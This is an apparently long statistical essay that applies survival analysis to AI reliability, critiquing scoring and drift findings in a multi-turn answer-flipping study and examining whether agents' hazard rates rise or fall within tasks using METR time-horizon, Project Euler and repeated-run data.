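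The scoring of censored conversations is a more likely explanation. A conversation that finishes without a failure has a recorded time of 8, the same as one that fails at turn 8. Standard versions of the Brier score give no weight to a case once its follow-up has ended without a failure. If survivors are recorded as censored at 8, only failures would count at that turn, and a model could score zero by predicting that every conversation fails. The same would happen if the code ignored the censoring marker and counted survivors as failures.

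The scores at the other turns suggest that the scoring code may have treated each turn as a separate case that "fails" at its own turn number. If every conversation contributes eight rows, one eighth of the cases would end at each turn, and the share surviving after turn t would be 1 − t/8. A forecaster with no other information would assign that probability to every case and get a Brier score of (t/8)(1 − t/8).

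| Turn | Log-normal AFT | (t/8)(1 − t/8) | Cox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.109 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.214 | 0.188 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.305 |
| 4 | 0.265 | 0.250 | 0.366 |
| 5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.409 |
| 6 | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.432 |
| 7 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.446 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.446 |

The log-normal scores rise and fall in nearly the same way as the formula, which would be a strange coincidence if the scores described real failure times. Under either of the rising curves that fit the monitor results, only about 10% of conversations have failed by the end of turn 3. A forecaster with no information about individual conversations could therefore score about 0.1 at that turn, while the log-normal model scores 0.259.

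The number of turns in the data also fits. Eight rows for each of 4,619 conversations would make 36,952, one more than the reported total. Nine models answering 700 questions give 6,300 first answers. If 4,619 of those were correct, the initial accuracy would be 73%. *Firm or Fickle?* reports the same average, though for an older set of six models.

The Cox scores fit the same explanation. If the scoring counted every case as a failure by turn 8, a model that forecast a 67% chance of survival would score 0.67², or about 0.45, which is what the Cox models got. The Cox models may have looked bad because they forecast that many conversations would survive.

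This is an inference from published scores, and only the analysis code could confirm it. If it is right, the consequences go beyond turn 8. Treating each turn as a failure makes the hazard rise from 1/8 at turn 1 to 1/7 at turn 2 and finally to 100% at turn 8, even if no model ever changes its answer. An AFT model would win the comparison by reproducing that artificial rise. The forecaster with no information would have an integrated score of 0.164, better than any of the nine models in the paper.

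### Does cumulative drift protect a conversation?

Li and colleagues convert each user prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart consecutive prompts are. They call this distance semantic drift. The study's most surprising result is that a large jump from one prompt to the next raises the hazard, while cumulative drift, the sum of all the jumps so far, appears to lower it. An earlier version of the paper reports hazard ratios for cumulative drift of about 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the AI model.

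Cumulative drift is a sum of jumps, so it can only grow as a conversation continues. If every jump is 0.3 and the first prompt counts as zero, a conversation that fails at turn 2 has a cumulative drift of 0.3, and one that lasts until turn 8 has 2.1. Cumulative drift would therefore be correlated with longer survival even if it had no effect on survival. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The classic example is concluding that winning many awards makes actors live longer, when actors who die young have had less time to win them.

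The bias is a particular danger for the AFT models, which use one summary of drift for the whole conversation. If that summary only covers turns up to the failure, it contains information about when the failure happened. This would also inflate the concordance index, since the model would be ranking failure times with a covariate that partly measures them.

The Cox model avoids the problem if the analyst sets it up correctly, because it compares conversations that have reached the same turn. Li and colleagues call the protective effect counterintuitive and suggest that a model may adapt after several shifts. They also mention that the adversarial pressure may fade.

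However, comparing conversations at the same turn doesn't remove selection. In the earlier example, fragile and robust questions have constant hazards of 20% and 2%. Suppose half the conversations, chosen at random, get one abrupt challenge that triples both hazards for that turn only. At the next turn, the pooled hazard is 7.4% after the abrupt challenge and 10.1% after an ordinary one, a ratio of 0.73. No model has adapted; the abrupt challenge looks protective because it removed more of the fragile questions.

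Cumulative drift depends only on the user's prompts, so it does not measure the model's behavior. When the script is fixed, those prompts differ between conversations mainly in the question. In the conversation that *Firm or Fickle?* prints, the user repeats the full question and its options after every challenge. Consecutive prompts are therefore more similar when the question is long, so low drift may partly indicate a long question. Including prompt length as a covariate removes some of this effect, but probably not all.

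The paper's results on drift also conflict. It describes cumulative drift as protective but labels the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk. In the earlier version, those conversations have a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones. Both could be true if the hazard ratio holds other covariates fixed and the medians don't, but then drift isn't a simple sign of resilience.

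Because the effect of drift seems to change over time, Li and colleagues treat the Cox hazard ratios mainly as descriptions of average effects. *Firm or Fickle?* acknowledges that the benchmark's challenges are written in advance and don't respond to what the model says. A real user who noticed the model hesitating might press harder at that point, which could produce a different hazard from the hazard under scripted challenges.

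A better experiment would randomly assign conversations to scripts containing the same eight challenges, with the large jumps early in some scripts and late in others. Comparing the groups' survival from turn 1 would give the total effect of the arrangement without selecting on survival. Randomisation would also separate the effect of turn number from the effect of each challenge. For the existing data, a life table of first failures for each model, split by type of challenge, would be more informative on this question than the nine fitted models.

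## AI agents on longer tasks: the half-life claim and its revision

The marshmallow and eight-turn experiments recorded the step at which each run failed, but METR gives AI agents tasks of many lengths and records only whether they complete each one. In May 2025 Ord read the resulting curve as a sign of a constant hazard. He gave up that view nine months later, after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data.

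### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a person 8 hours. METR paid skilled professionals to make timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took.

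Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve for each agent:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR describes this as a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. It is also the log-logistic survival function from the first section, with λ = 1/h.

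A survival curve built this way compares success rates on different tasks rather than tracking when each run fails. If an agent completes 60% of two-hour tasks and 45% of four-hour tasks, the curve implies that a quarter of the runs still going at two hours fail in the next two. But if the four-hour tasks happened to be easier and the agent completed 65% of them, the implied hazard between two and four hours would be negative, which is impossible. Such cases don't show up under METR's formula because it forces success to decline with task length.

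### Ord's half-life

Ord's argument starts with a task made up of a chain of equal subtasks. The agent must get every one right, and its chance of failing is the same at each subtask, regardless of what happened before. If it completes an hour's work 80% of the time, it completes two hours' work 64% of the time and three hours' work 51% of the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing the first day, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

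The argument assumes that the agent can't repair a failed subtask, so Ord suggested that if success declines exponentially, agents must be bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had some evidence that recovery was improving. They sorted failed runs by cause and found that 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

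If the hazard is constant, every agent's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon does depend on the shape of the curve, though. For a Weibull curve it is 0.32^(1/k), so a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a k of about 0.8. Kwa and colleagues say that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth of 50% horizons across their models, which corresponds to a k of about 0.7. The published horizons therefore already suggested a falling hazard, which corresponds to a k below 1.

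Part of the shortfall came from a mistake in METR's software. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the software penalized steep slopes until March 2026. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

Ord also pointed out that the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively. A constant hazard that halves every seven months would produce this, but so would any other hazard that shrinks by the same factor at all times, as Ord says in the web version of the essay. So the matching doubling times give no reason to prefer a constant hazard to a falling one.

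Ord checked the fit by drawing exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. They fitted better than METR's curve for some agents and worse for others, but he preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two. He called the evidence only suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

Ord also noticed that people didn't follow the pattern. The professionals succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their rate was still above 20%. Ord thought they might be better at fixing their mistakes, or the chart might be mixing people of different ability.

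### Hamilton's Weibull fits

Hamilton (January 2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model and for the human professionals, ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and sitting at about 0.37 for the professionals. At k = 0.6 the hazard drops by 24% each time task length doubles, and at k = 0.37 it drops by 35%.

More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but k did not correlate with capability. Progress seemed to scale down the hazard curve without changing its shape.

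Hamilton's explanation is that agents become more reliable as a task goes on. He suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Zhao shows that a curve fitted across tasks can't reveal the hazard within any of them, so the data can't support this explanation. The human figure is especially hard to interpret because it pools people of different ability, and because the task lengths come from the successful attempts of the same people whose success rate is being measured.

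Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve. Each fitted seven AI models better than the other did, and a combined analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. The two curves are almost identical in the middle, where most of the information is. He warned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, particularly for early models that fail nearly everything beyond the shortest tasks.

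Two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the hazard probably falls. He was convinced because the Weibull shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a Weibull curve can never fit worse than an exponential one.

The fourteen low estimates of k are much weaker evidence than fourteen independent experiments would be, because all the models attempted the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues warn that errors in their horizon estimates are highly correlated between models, since tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. If the suite contains a few very hard short tasks and a few easy long ones, k will come out too low for every model. Even so, the exponential now looks like a poor description of METR's pooled data, since the 80% horizons also count against it.

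Whether a lower k is better depends on the length of the task. Suppose an agent with k = 0.6 and a person with k = 0.37 both have a 50% horizon of 10 hours. On 40-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 20% of the time and the person 31%. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 84% of the time and the person 74%.

Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for Claude Opus 4.5 was close to that of other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which is what a low, human-like k would produce. Ord suspected noise, since there is little data on any one model.

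### What a 10-hour horizon leaves open

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of exactly 10 hours. The horizon at any other success rate p depends on the curve:

- Constant hazard: 10 × ln(1/p)/ln 2
- Weibull: 10 × (ln(1/p)/ln 2)^(1/k)
- Log-logistic: 10 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The table uses k = 0.6 and β = 0.8.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 6 seconds |
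| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 1.9 minutes |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 33 hours | 74 hours | 156 hours |

At 80% success, the Weibull and log-logistic horizons differ by less than 20 minutes. At 99%, they differ by a factor of almost four, and the constant-hazard horizon is 17 times as long as the Weibull horizon. METR can't check the most extreme values in the table, because its shortest tasks take a person about a second and its longest about 30 hours.

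For the curves Hamilton fitted, Ord puts the Weibull 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one. This gap is larger than the one in the table because its size depends on the curves' slopes. With k = 0.6, a factor of 20 would require a β of about 1.1. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Testing agents on many short tasks is the most obvious way to find out which model fits best. On one-minute tasks, the agent in the example would fail 0.1% of the time under a constant hazard, 1.5% under the Weibull and 0.6% under the log-logistic. An evaluator would need about 800 different one-minute tasks for an 80% chance of telling the Weibull from the log-logistic. At failure rates near 0.01%, Hamilton thinks it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

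The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring script, the failure rate rises by a percentage point, which is more than the difference between the two curves. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon, and says it expects that horizon to grow at about the same pace as the others. That may be right, but a user can't tell from a growth rate whether the horizon today is 31 seconds or 9 minutes.

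### METR's latest measurements

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them 8 hours or longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

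The suite that Ord used also had few tasks in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, which is where the best models of 2025 had their 50% horizons.

A handful of tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 12 hours on the full suite but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 does unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these problems.

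In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original paper's main authors says many people overstate the precision of the measurements. That warning applies even more strongly to k and β, because they depend on how the success rate changes with task length, not just on where it crosses 50%.

### Easy failures and noisy lengths

Two features of the data can make the hazard appear to fall more steeply than it does. The first is that agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the whole fitted curve shallower. This raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

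METR tested the effect on Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours. Those horizons imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9, which means the hazard still falls over time, but much less steeply.

Some of those easy failures may come from a real early risk, such as misreading the instructions. Others could come from a flaw in a particular task. METR's data don't distinguish between these two causes.

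The second feature is noise in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, or a factor of 4 when a researcher has estimated the length instead. A group of tasks labelled as two hours long may therefore include some that take 40 minutes and some that take 6 hours. Averaging over them makes the success curve shallower, so the hazard seems to fall.

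To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, saw how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. In the Weibull fit for Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50% horizon from roughly 11 hours to 6 hours 49 minutes and raised the 80% horizon from roughly 68 minutes to 74 minutes, which corresponds to a rise in k from about 0.5 to about 0.66. The method is crude, and METR stresses that adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. But k rose, as expected, so Hamilton's estimates of k, which make no such correction, are probably too low.

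METR also compared ways of fitting the curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A log-logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models predicted best. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual fit, in which each model has its own slope. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information, which may be why Ord's puzzle about Opus 4.5 has no clear answer.

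METR did not try the exponential. But once all models share a slope, a log-logistic curve needs only one parameter per model, the same as the exponential, so Ord's original argument from simplicity is much weaker.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated the shape of the curve from the data, using a flexible function to convert human time into difficulty for AI. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Their curves predicted held-out results better overall than a log-logistic with a shared slope, which in turn beat METR's usual fit on all but one of 12 measures.

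If this is read as a survival curve, agents fail in the first two minutes, almost never fail between minute 2 and minute 30, and then start failing again. The exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves can't have that shape. So even the revised claim, that the hazard declines, may describe only the broad trend.

The 30-minute tasks in METR's suite are probably about as easy for an AI as the 2-minute ones. This is more plausible than agents almost never failing between the 2nd and 30th minutes of every long task. Kwa and colleagues noticed a similar sudden change in success rates at one minute, where the suite switches from single-step questions to tasks that an agent has to work through with tools.

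### Project Euler

Ord's claim has some support outside METR's tasks. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) examined 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming. They measured a problem's length by the geometric mean of its five fastest human solution times, counted from when the site published it.

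For each system, they sorted the problems by length into six groups and fitted an exponential curve to the groups' average success rates. The median R² across 22 systems was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-5.4 had an R² of 0.994 and a half-life of 4.07 hours.

A high R² on six points is weak evidence for a particular curve. The fit forces the line through 100% success at time zero, so the groups with the longest problems largely determine its slope. It also leaves out any group in which a system solved nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, even though such a group could be the best evidence that the hazard rises. With seven or eight groups instead of six, the R² for GPT-5.4 drops to between 0.85 and 0.89.

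Holmes and Schmitt describe the result as encouraging but not decisive. They point out that a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one mathematical insight, after which little work remains, so it is a poor match for a long chain of subtasks.

They also fitted METR's curve to the same data, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon provides another check. This ratio would be 0.32 if the hazard were constant. It is higher for 18 of the 19 systems whose horizons they list, with a median of 0.49, which corresponds to a Weibull k of about 1.6. The pooled hazard on these problems seems to rise with human time, and only GPT-5.4's is close to constant.

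Claude Opus 4.6 appears in both datasets. Its horizons imply a k of about 0.5 on METR's tasks and 1.2 on Project Euler. The intervals are wide, but a difference that large suggests that k depends on the tasks at least as much as on the agent.

A model's horizon also depends on how the evaluator measures human time. Holmes and Schmitt recalculated the horizons of the three strongest models using the 50 fastest human solutions instead of the 5 fastest.

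| AI model | Ratio, 5 fastest | Implied k | Ratio, 50 fastest | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 0.39 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.51 | 1.7 | 0.34 | 1.1 |

Both cases use the same attempts and differ only in the human times. The 50 fastest solvers include people who started hours or days after a problem appeared, which stretches the time scale by different amounts for different problems. With the longer times, GPT-5.4's 50% horizon grows from 4 hours to 107, so the second ratio relies on considerable extrapolation. Still, an analyst using the five fastest solvers would conclude that GPT-5.4's hazard is constant, while one using the 50 fastest would conclude that it falls about as steeply as Ord now believes it does on METR's tasks.

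## What repeated runs of the same task reveal

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might solve half of the tasks every time and never solve the others. METR's success curve would be the same in both cases. But if the agent attempts each task eight times, it will get the same result all eight times on fewer than 1% of tasks in the first case and on every task in the second.

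The agents in METR's data are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task were either all successes or all failures 83% of the time. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, and its runs were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time.

In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Zhao uses this agreement between runs to examine whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. The success curve alone isn't enough to tell.

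### What the success curve can't rule out

A mixture of constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with β at most 1. The more unequal the hazards are, the lower β is.

Zhao extends this to hazards that change within a task. In this frailty model, the agent's chance of completing a task is

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

- t is the length of the task in human time, and s sets the time scale.
- Z is the task's frailty.
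- k is the Weibull shape within each task, and all tasks share it.

A log-logistic success curve with slope β can come from any within-task k that is at least β, but not from a smaller one. For very short tasks, each halving of task length divides the failure rate on the log-logistic curve by nearly 2^β, while in the frailty model it divides each task's failure probability by at most 2^k. If k were smaller than β, the failure rate would therefore fall too slowly to match the curve. A larger k can still match it, because some tasks are so hard that the agent fails them even when they are short, which slows the fall in the pooled failure rate.

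So if β = 0.8, the hazard within tasks could be falling (with k between 0.8 and 1), constant or rising. Only a β above 1 would settle which, because k would then have to be above 1 too, meaning the hazard rises. The published horizons allow a rough check, because β is below 1 whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons are 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter, so its β is about 1.

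Weibull fits have the same limitation. A pooled k of 0.6 shows only that the within-task k is at least 0.6. The low values in Hamilton (2026), which persuaded Ord that hazards decline as a task goes on, are therefore compatible with rising hazards. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and very unequal difficulty, a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a k of 0.53.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

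This would be a minor worry if tasks of the same length were about equally hard. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses an item-response model to estimate how much their difficulty varies. Such models come from educational testing, where they estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions.

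Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. A one-hour task could easily be as hard for an AI as a typical task of 13 minutes or of nearly 5 hours.

That spread in task difficulty is enough to explain the pooled Weibull fits. By a rough calculation, it would produce a pooled k of about 0.65 if every task had a constant hazard, and about 0.8 if the hazard within every task rose with k = 2. Hamilton's estimates for the leading models run from 0.6 to 0.9, so they fit a constant hazard within each task about as well as a steeply rising one.

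Moss treats the human times as exact, so some of the estimated spread is timing error. A statistician who works with METR replied that including tasks without measured human times probably inflated the spread further. The spread affects time horizons as well as the hazard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculates an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes on tasks drawn at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. When the same statistician estimated the spread from human-timed tasks only, the 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's.

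Moss originally argued that METR's published figures describe tasks of average difficulty and so overstate what agents can do. A METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to every task at each length, which makes its horizons closer to those for random tasks. Moss then agreed that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but did not agree that the two kinds of horizon are the same.

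Nguyen and Fithian also use an item-response model, but with fewer restrictions. Besides the flexible difficulty curve described earlier, their model lets similar tasks share part of their difficulty and lets the spread vary with task length. They still expected an agent's runs on the same task to agree more than the task's difficulty would predict, since an agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task, so they added a correlation between runs. They aimed to estimate horizons more accurately, so they didn't study what the agreement implies about the hazard.

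### Two runs of the same task

If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is p². Squaring the formula for p doubles the exponent, and the factor of 2 can move inside the brackets:

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance of succeeding once on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Because this is true for every value of Z, it is also true of the average over tasks:

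Pr(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task with the same frailty. If the hazard rises during a run, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, so the agent is less likely to complete the long run than to complete both short ones.

For an agent whose success curve has β = 0.8, the chance that two runs at its 50% horizon both succeed is 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)).

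| Within-task k | Hazard within a task | Both runs succeed | Length at which one run succeeds equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 0.33 | 2.4 times the horizon |
| 1 | Constant | 0.36 | 2 times the horizon |
| 2 | Rises | 0.43 | 1.4 times the horizon |

All three rows have the same success curve, so running each task only once could not distinguish them, however many tasks were run. If half the tasks were always solved and the other half never, two runs of the same task would both succeed half the time.

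The comparison with tasks twice as long doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. If the hazard in a task never rises, the second hour is no riskier than the first, so the chance of completing two hours is at least the square of the chance of completing one. So if two runs of the same task are both successful more often than a single run of a task twice as long, the hazard must rise in at least some tasks, provided the longer tasks have the same mix of difficulties. Zhao proves a version of this for any hazard shape that all tasks share.

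The formula also applies to more runs. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/k), which is 4 if the hazard is constant. Zhao cites a preprint in which Merlet Echavarría (2026) found an average factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 in METR's data, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6 in the frailty model. Merlet Echavarría interpreted the factor as a measure of reliability and didn't discuss the hazard within tasks.

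### The METR reanalysis

Zhao first fits a log-logistic curve to each AI model's success rates, as METR does, and then calculates, for each task, the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. For example, if an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, or 54%. Finally, Zhao measures how far the whole curve has to shift towards shorter tasks to match these shares. A shift by a factor of 2 means a constant hazard, and a smaller shift means a rising one.

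The data come from METR's original suite of 170 tasks (TH1.0, with about 41,600 runs) and its expanded suite of 228 (TH1.1, with about 24,000). The suites share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. Zhao counts a model as frontier if its 50% horizon in this analysis is at least 100 minutes, which gives five frontier models in TH1.0 and ten in TH1.1.

Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, most of which reuse the same runs, none of the formal 95% intervals lies entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard and doesn't claim to have ruled one out.

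Most intervals for the frontier models suggest a rising hazard. With all pairs of runs included, the interval for k is entirely above 1 for all five models in TH1.0 and nine of the ten in TH1.1.

Runs that start together may share a cause of failure, such as a server fault, which would make k look too large. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with a new batch beginning whenever a run started more than an hour after the previous one. In TH1.1, only five of the ten frontier models had enough such pairs. The table shows k and β, converted from the published estimates of 1/k and 1/β.

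| Release | AI model | β of the success curve | Within-task k | 95% interval for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | o4-mini | 0.92 | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.1 |
| TH1.0 | o3 | 1.07 | 2.6 | 1.3 to 5.8 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5 | 1.11 | 3.3 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| TH1.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 1.3 to 6.2 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.88 | 4.1 | 1.6 to 33 |
| TH1.1 | Claude 4 Opus | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| TH1.1 | o3 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
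| TH1.1 | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.4 |
| TH1.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.69 | 1.9 | 1.04 to 3.7 |
| TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 0.95 to 3.6 |

All five intervals in TH1.0 lie above 1, as do three of the five in TH1.1. The intervals are too wide to show how steeply the hazard changes, even where the direction seems clear. Zhao also doesn't correct for testing many models, and the interval for GPT-5.3-Codex only just excludes a constant hazard.

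In TH1.0, the success curves for o3 and GPT-5 already pointed to a rising hazard, because β was above 1. In TH1.1, β is below 1 for both models. This may be partly because METR added tasks that it thinks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The result for TH1.1 also depends on how METR obtained the human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's value instead. When the analysis includes only tasks timed by human baselines, none of the ten frontier models in TH1.1 has an interval entirely above 1, while three of the five in TH1.0 still do.

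Leaving out tasks widens the intervals and also changes the estimates. Across all the TH1.1 models that Zhao could analyse, a typical k is about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with only human-timed tasks and 1.0 with only estimated ones. One possible reason both subsets give a lower k than the full set is that estimated tasks are harder for AI than human-timed tasks with the same labelled length. Estimated tasks also make up most of the longest tasks, so combining the two groups would make success fall faster with length than it does in either group. Zhao mentions the mix of tasks and errors in the human times as possible explanations but can't confirm either.

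The paper also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text, and that the author checked the proofs and results. The two-run formula is easy to verify by hand, but the reanalysis is harder and would benefit from an independent replication.

### What the estimates assume

Independence between runs matters most, because any leftover correlation pushes the estimate towards a rising hazard. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of 0.1 turns a true k of 2 into an estimate of 2.7. Explaining away the result for any frontier model would require a correlation of at least 0.26 in TH1.1 and at least 0.57 in TH1.0.

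Zhao compared pairs within a batch to pairs from different batches and found no clear sign of extra correlation. But this check would detect a correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time, and for the TH1.0 frontier models it can't exclude correlations as high as 0.82. Using different batches avoids the problem unless the cause lasts across batches, as a fault that takes several days to fix might.

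Some runs of a task may be riskier than others from the start, but this is less of a concern. As with the chatbot's first answers, such differences can only make the pooled hazard fall, so they can't explain a k above 1.

The model also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. This is doubtful for METR's suite, where the shortest tasks are single-step questions and the longest are large software and machine-learning projects. In another of Zhao's examples, the mix of tasks changes with length, and the estimate of k comes out as either 1.4 or 3.1 when the true value is 2. The main result did hold in one relevant check, where removing the single-step tasks left the counts at five of five and nine of ten.

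The method also assumes that the success curve is log-logistic, which conflicts with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Where the curve is flat, doubling the length of a task barely lowers the success rate, but the chance that two runs both succeed is still lower than the chance that one does. The method would therefore show a falling hazard there and a rising one on the steeper parts of the curve. Averaging over both could bias the estimate in either direction.

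Zhao replaced the log-logistic with a flexible curve that only had to decline. The resulting intervals all included a constant hazard and were too wide to be useful. Another check is to estimate k from sets of three runs instead of two. In TH1.1, the two estimates differ significantly for 5 of 20 AI models. Chance alone would produce about one such difference, so the statistical model is probably wrong for some of these AI models. Only one of the five is a frontier model.

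Random errors in the human times make k look too small, which is the opposite of the effect of correlated runs. A noise correction like the one METR tried raised the median k for the frontier models from about 1.9 to 2.3 in TH1.1 and from 2.6 to 2.9 in TH1.0. But Zhao shows that the correction raises k too much if the true times scatter randomly around the recorded ones, as they might when an expert assigns the same estimate to many different tasks.

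Choosing which tasks to rerun or keep can also bias the result. An evaluator might reasonably drop tasks that every model solves or that none does, because they don't help to rank the models. In a simulated case with a constant hazard, dropping them lowered the estimate of k from 1 to 0.6. This happens because dropping them removes much of the agreement between runs, which the method needs.

### Rising hazards or harder long tasks

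Even if all these assumptions hold, we must also assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task before we can conclude from a k above 1 that agents become less reliable as they work. We can't test that extra assumption with METR's data, because each task has only one length.

Alternatively, longer tasks may be harder from the start. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of all one-hour tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. It succeeds in 50% of single runs, and two runs of the same task both succeed 41% of the time. If two-hour tasks had the same hazards per minute, the agent would also succeed on 41% of them, and the method would correctly indicate a constant hazard.

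Suppose the hazard is still constant within every task, but 50% higher per minute on two-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks. The agent's success rate on two-hour tasks then drops to 36.5%. Since 41% is higher than 36.5%, the method gives k = 1.58, a rising hazard, even though the agent never becomes less reliable during a task.

If k is 2, which is close to several estimates in the table, the hazard per minute doubles each time the task length doubles. This could happen if the risk per agent step were constant but a task that takes a person twice as long took the agent four times as many steps. Zhao accepts that METR's data are consistent with either reading.

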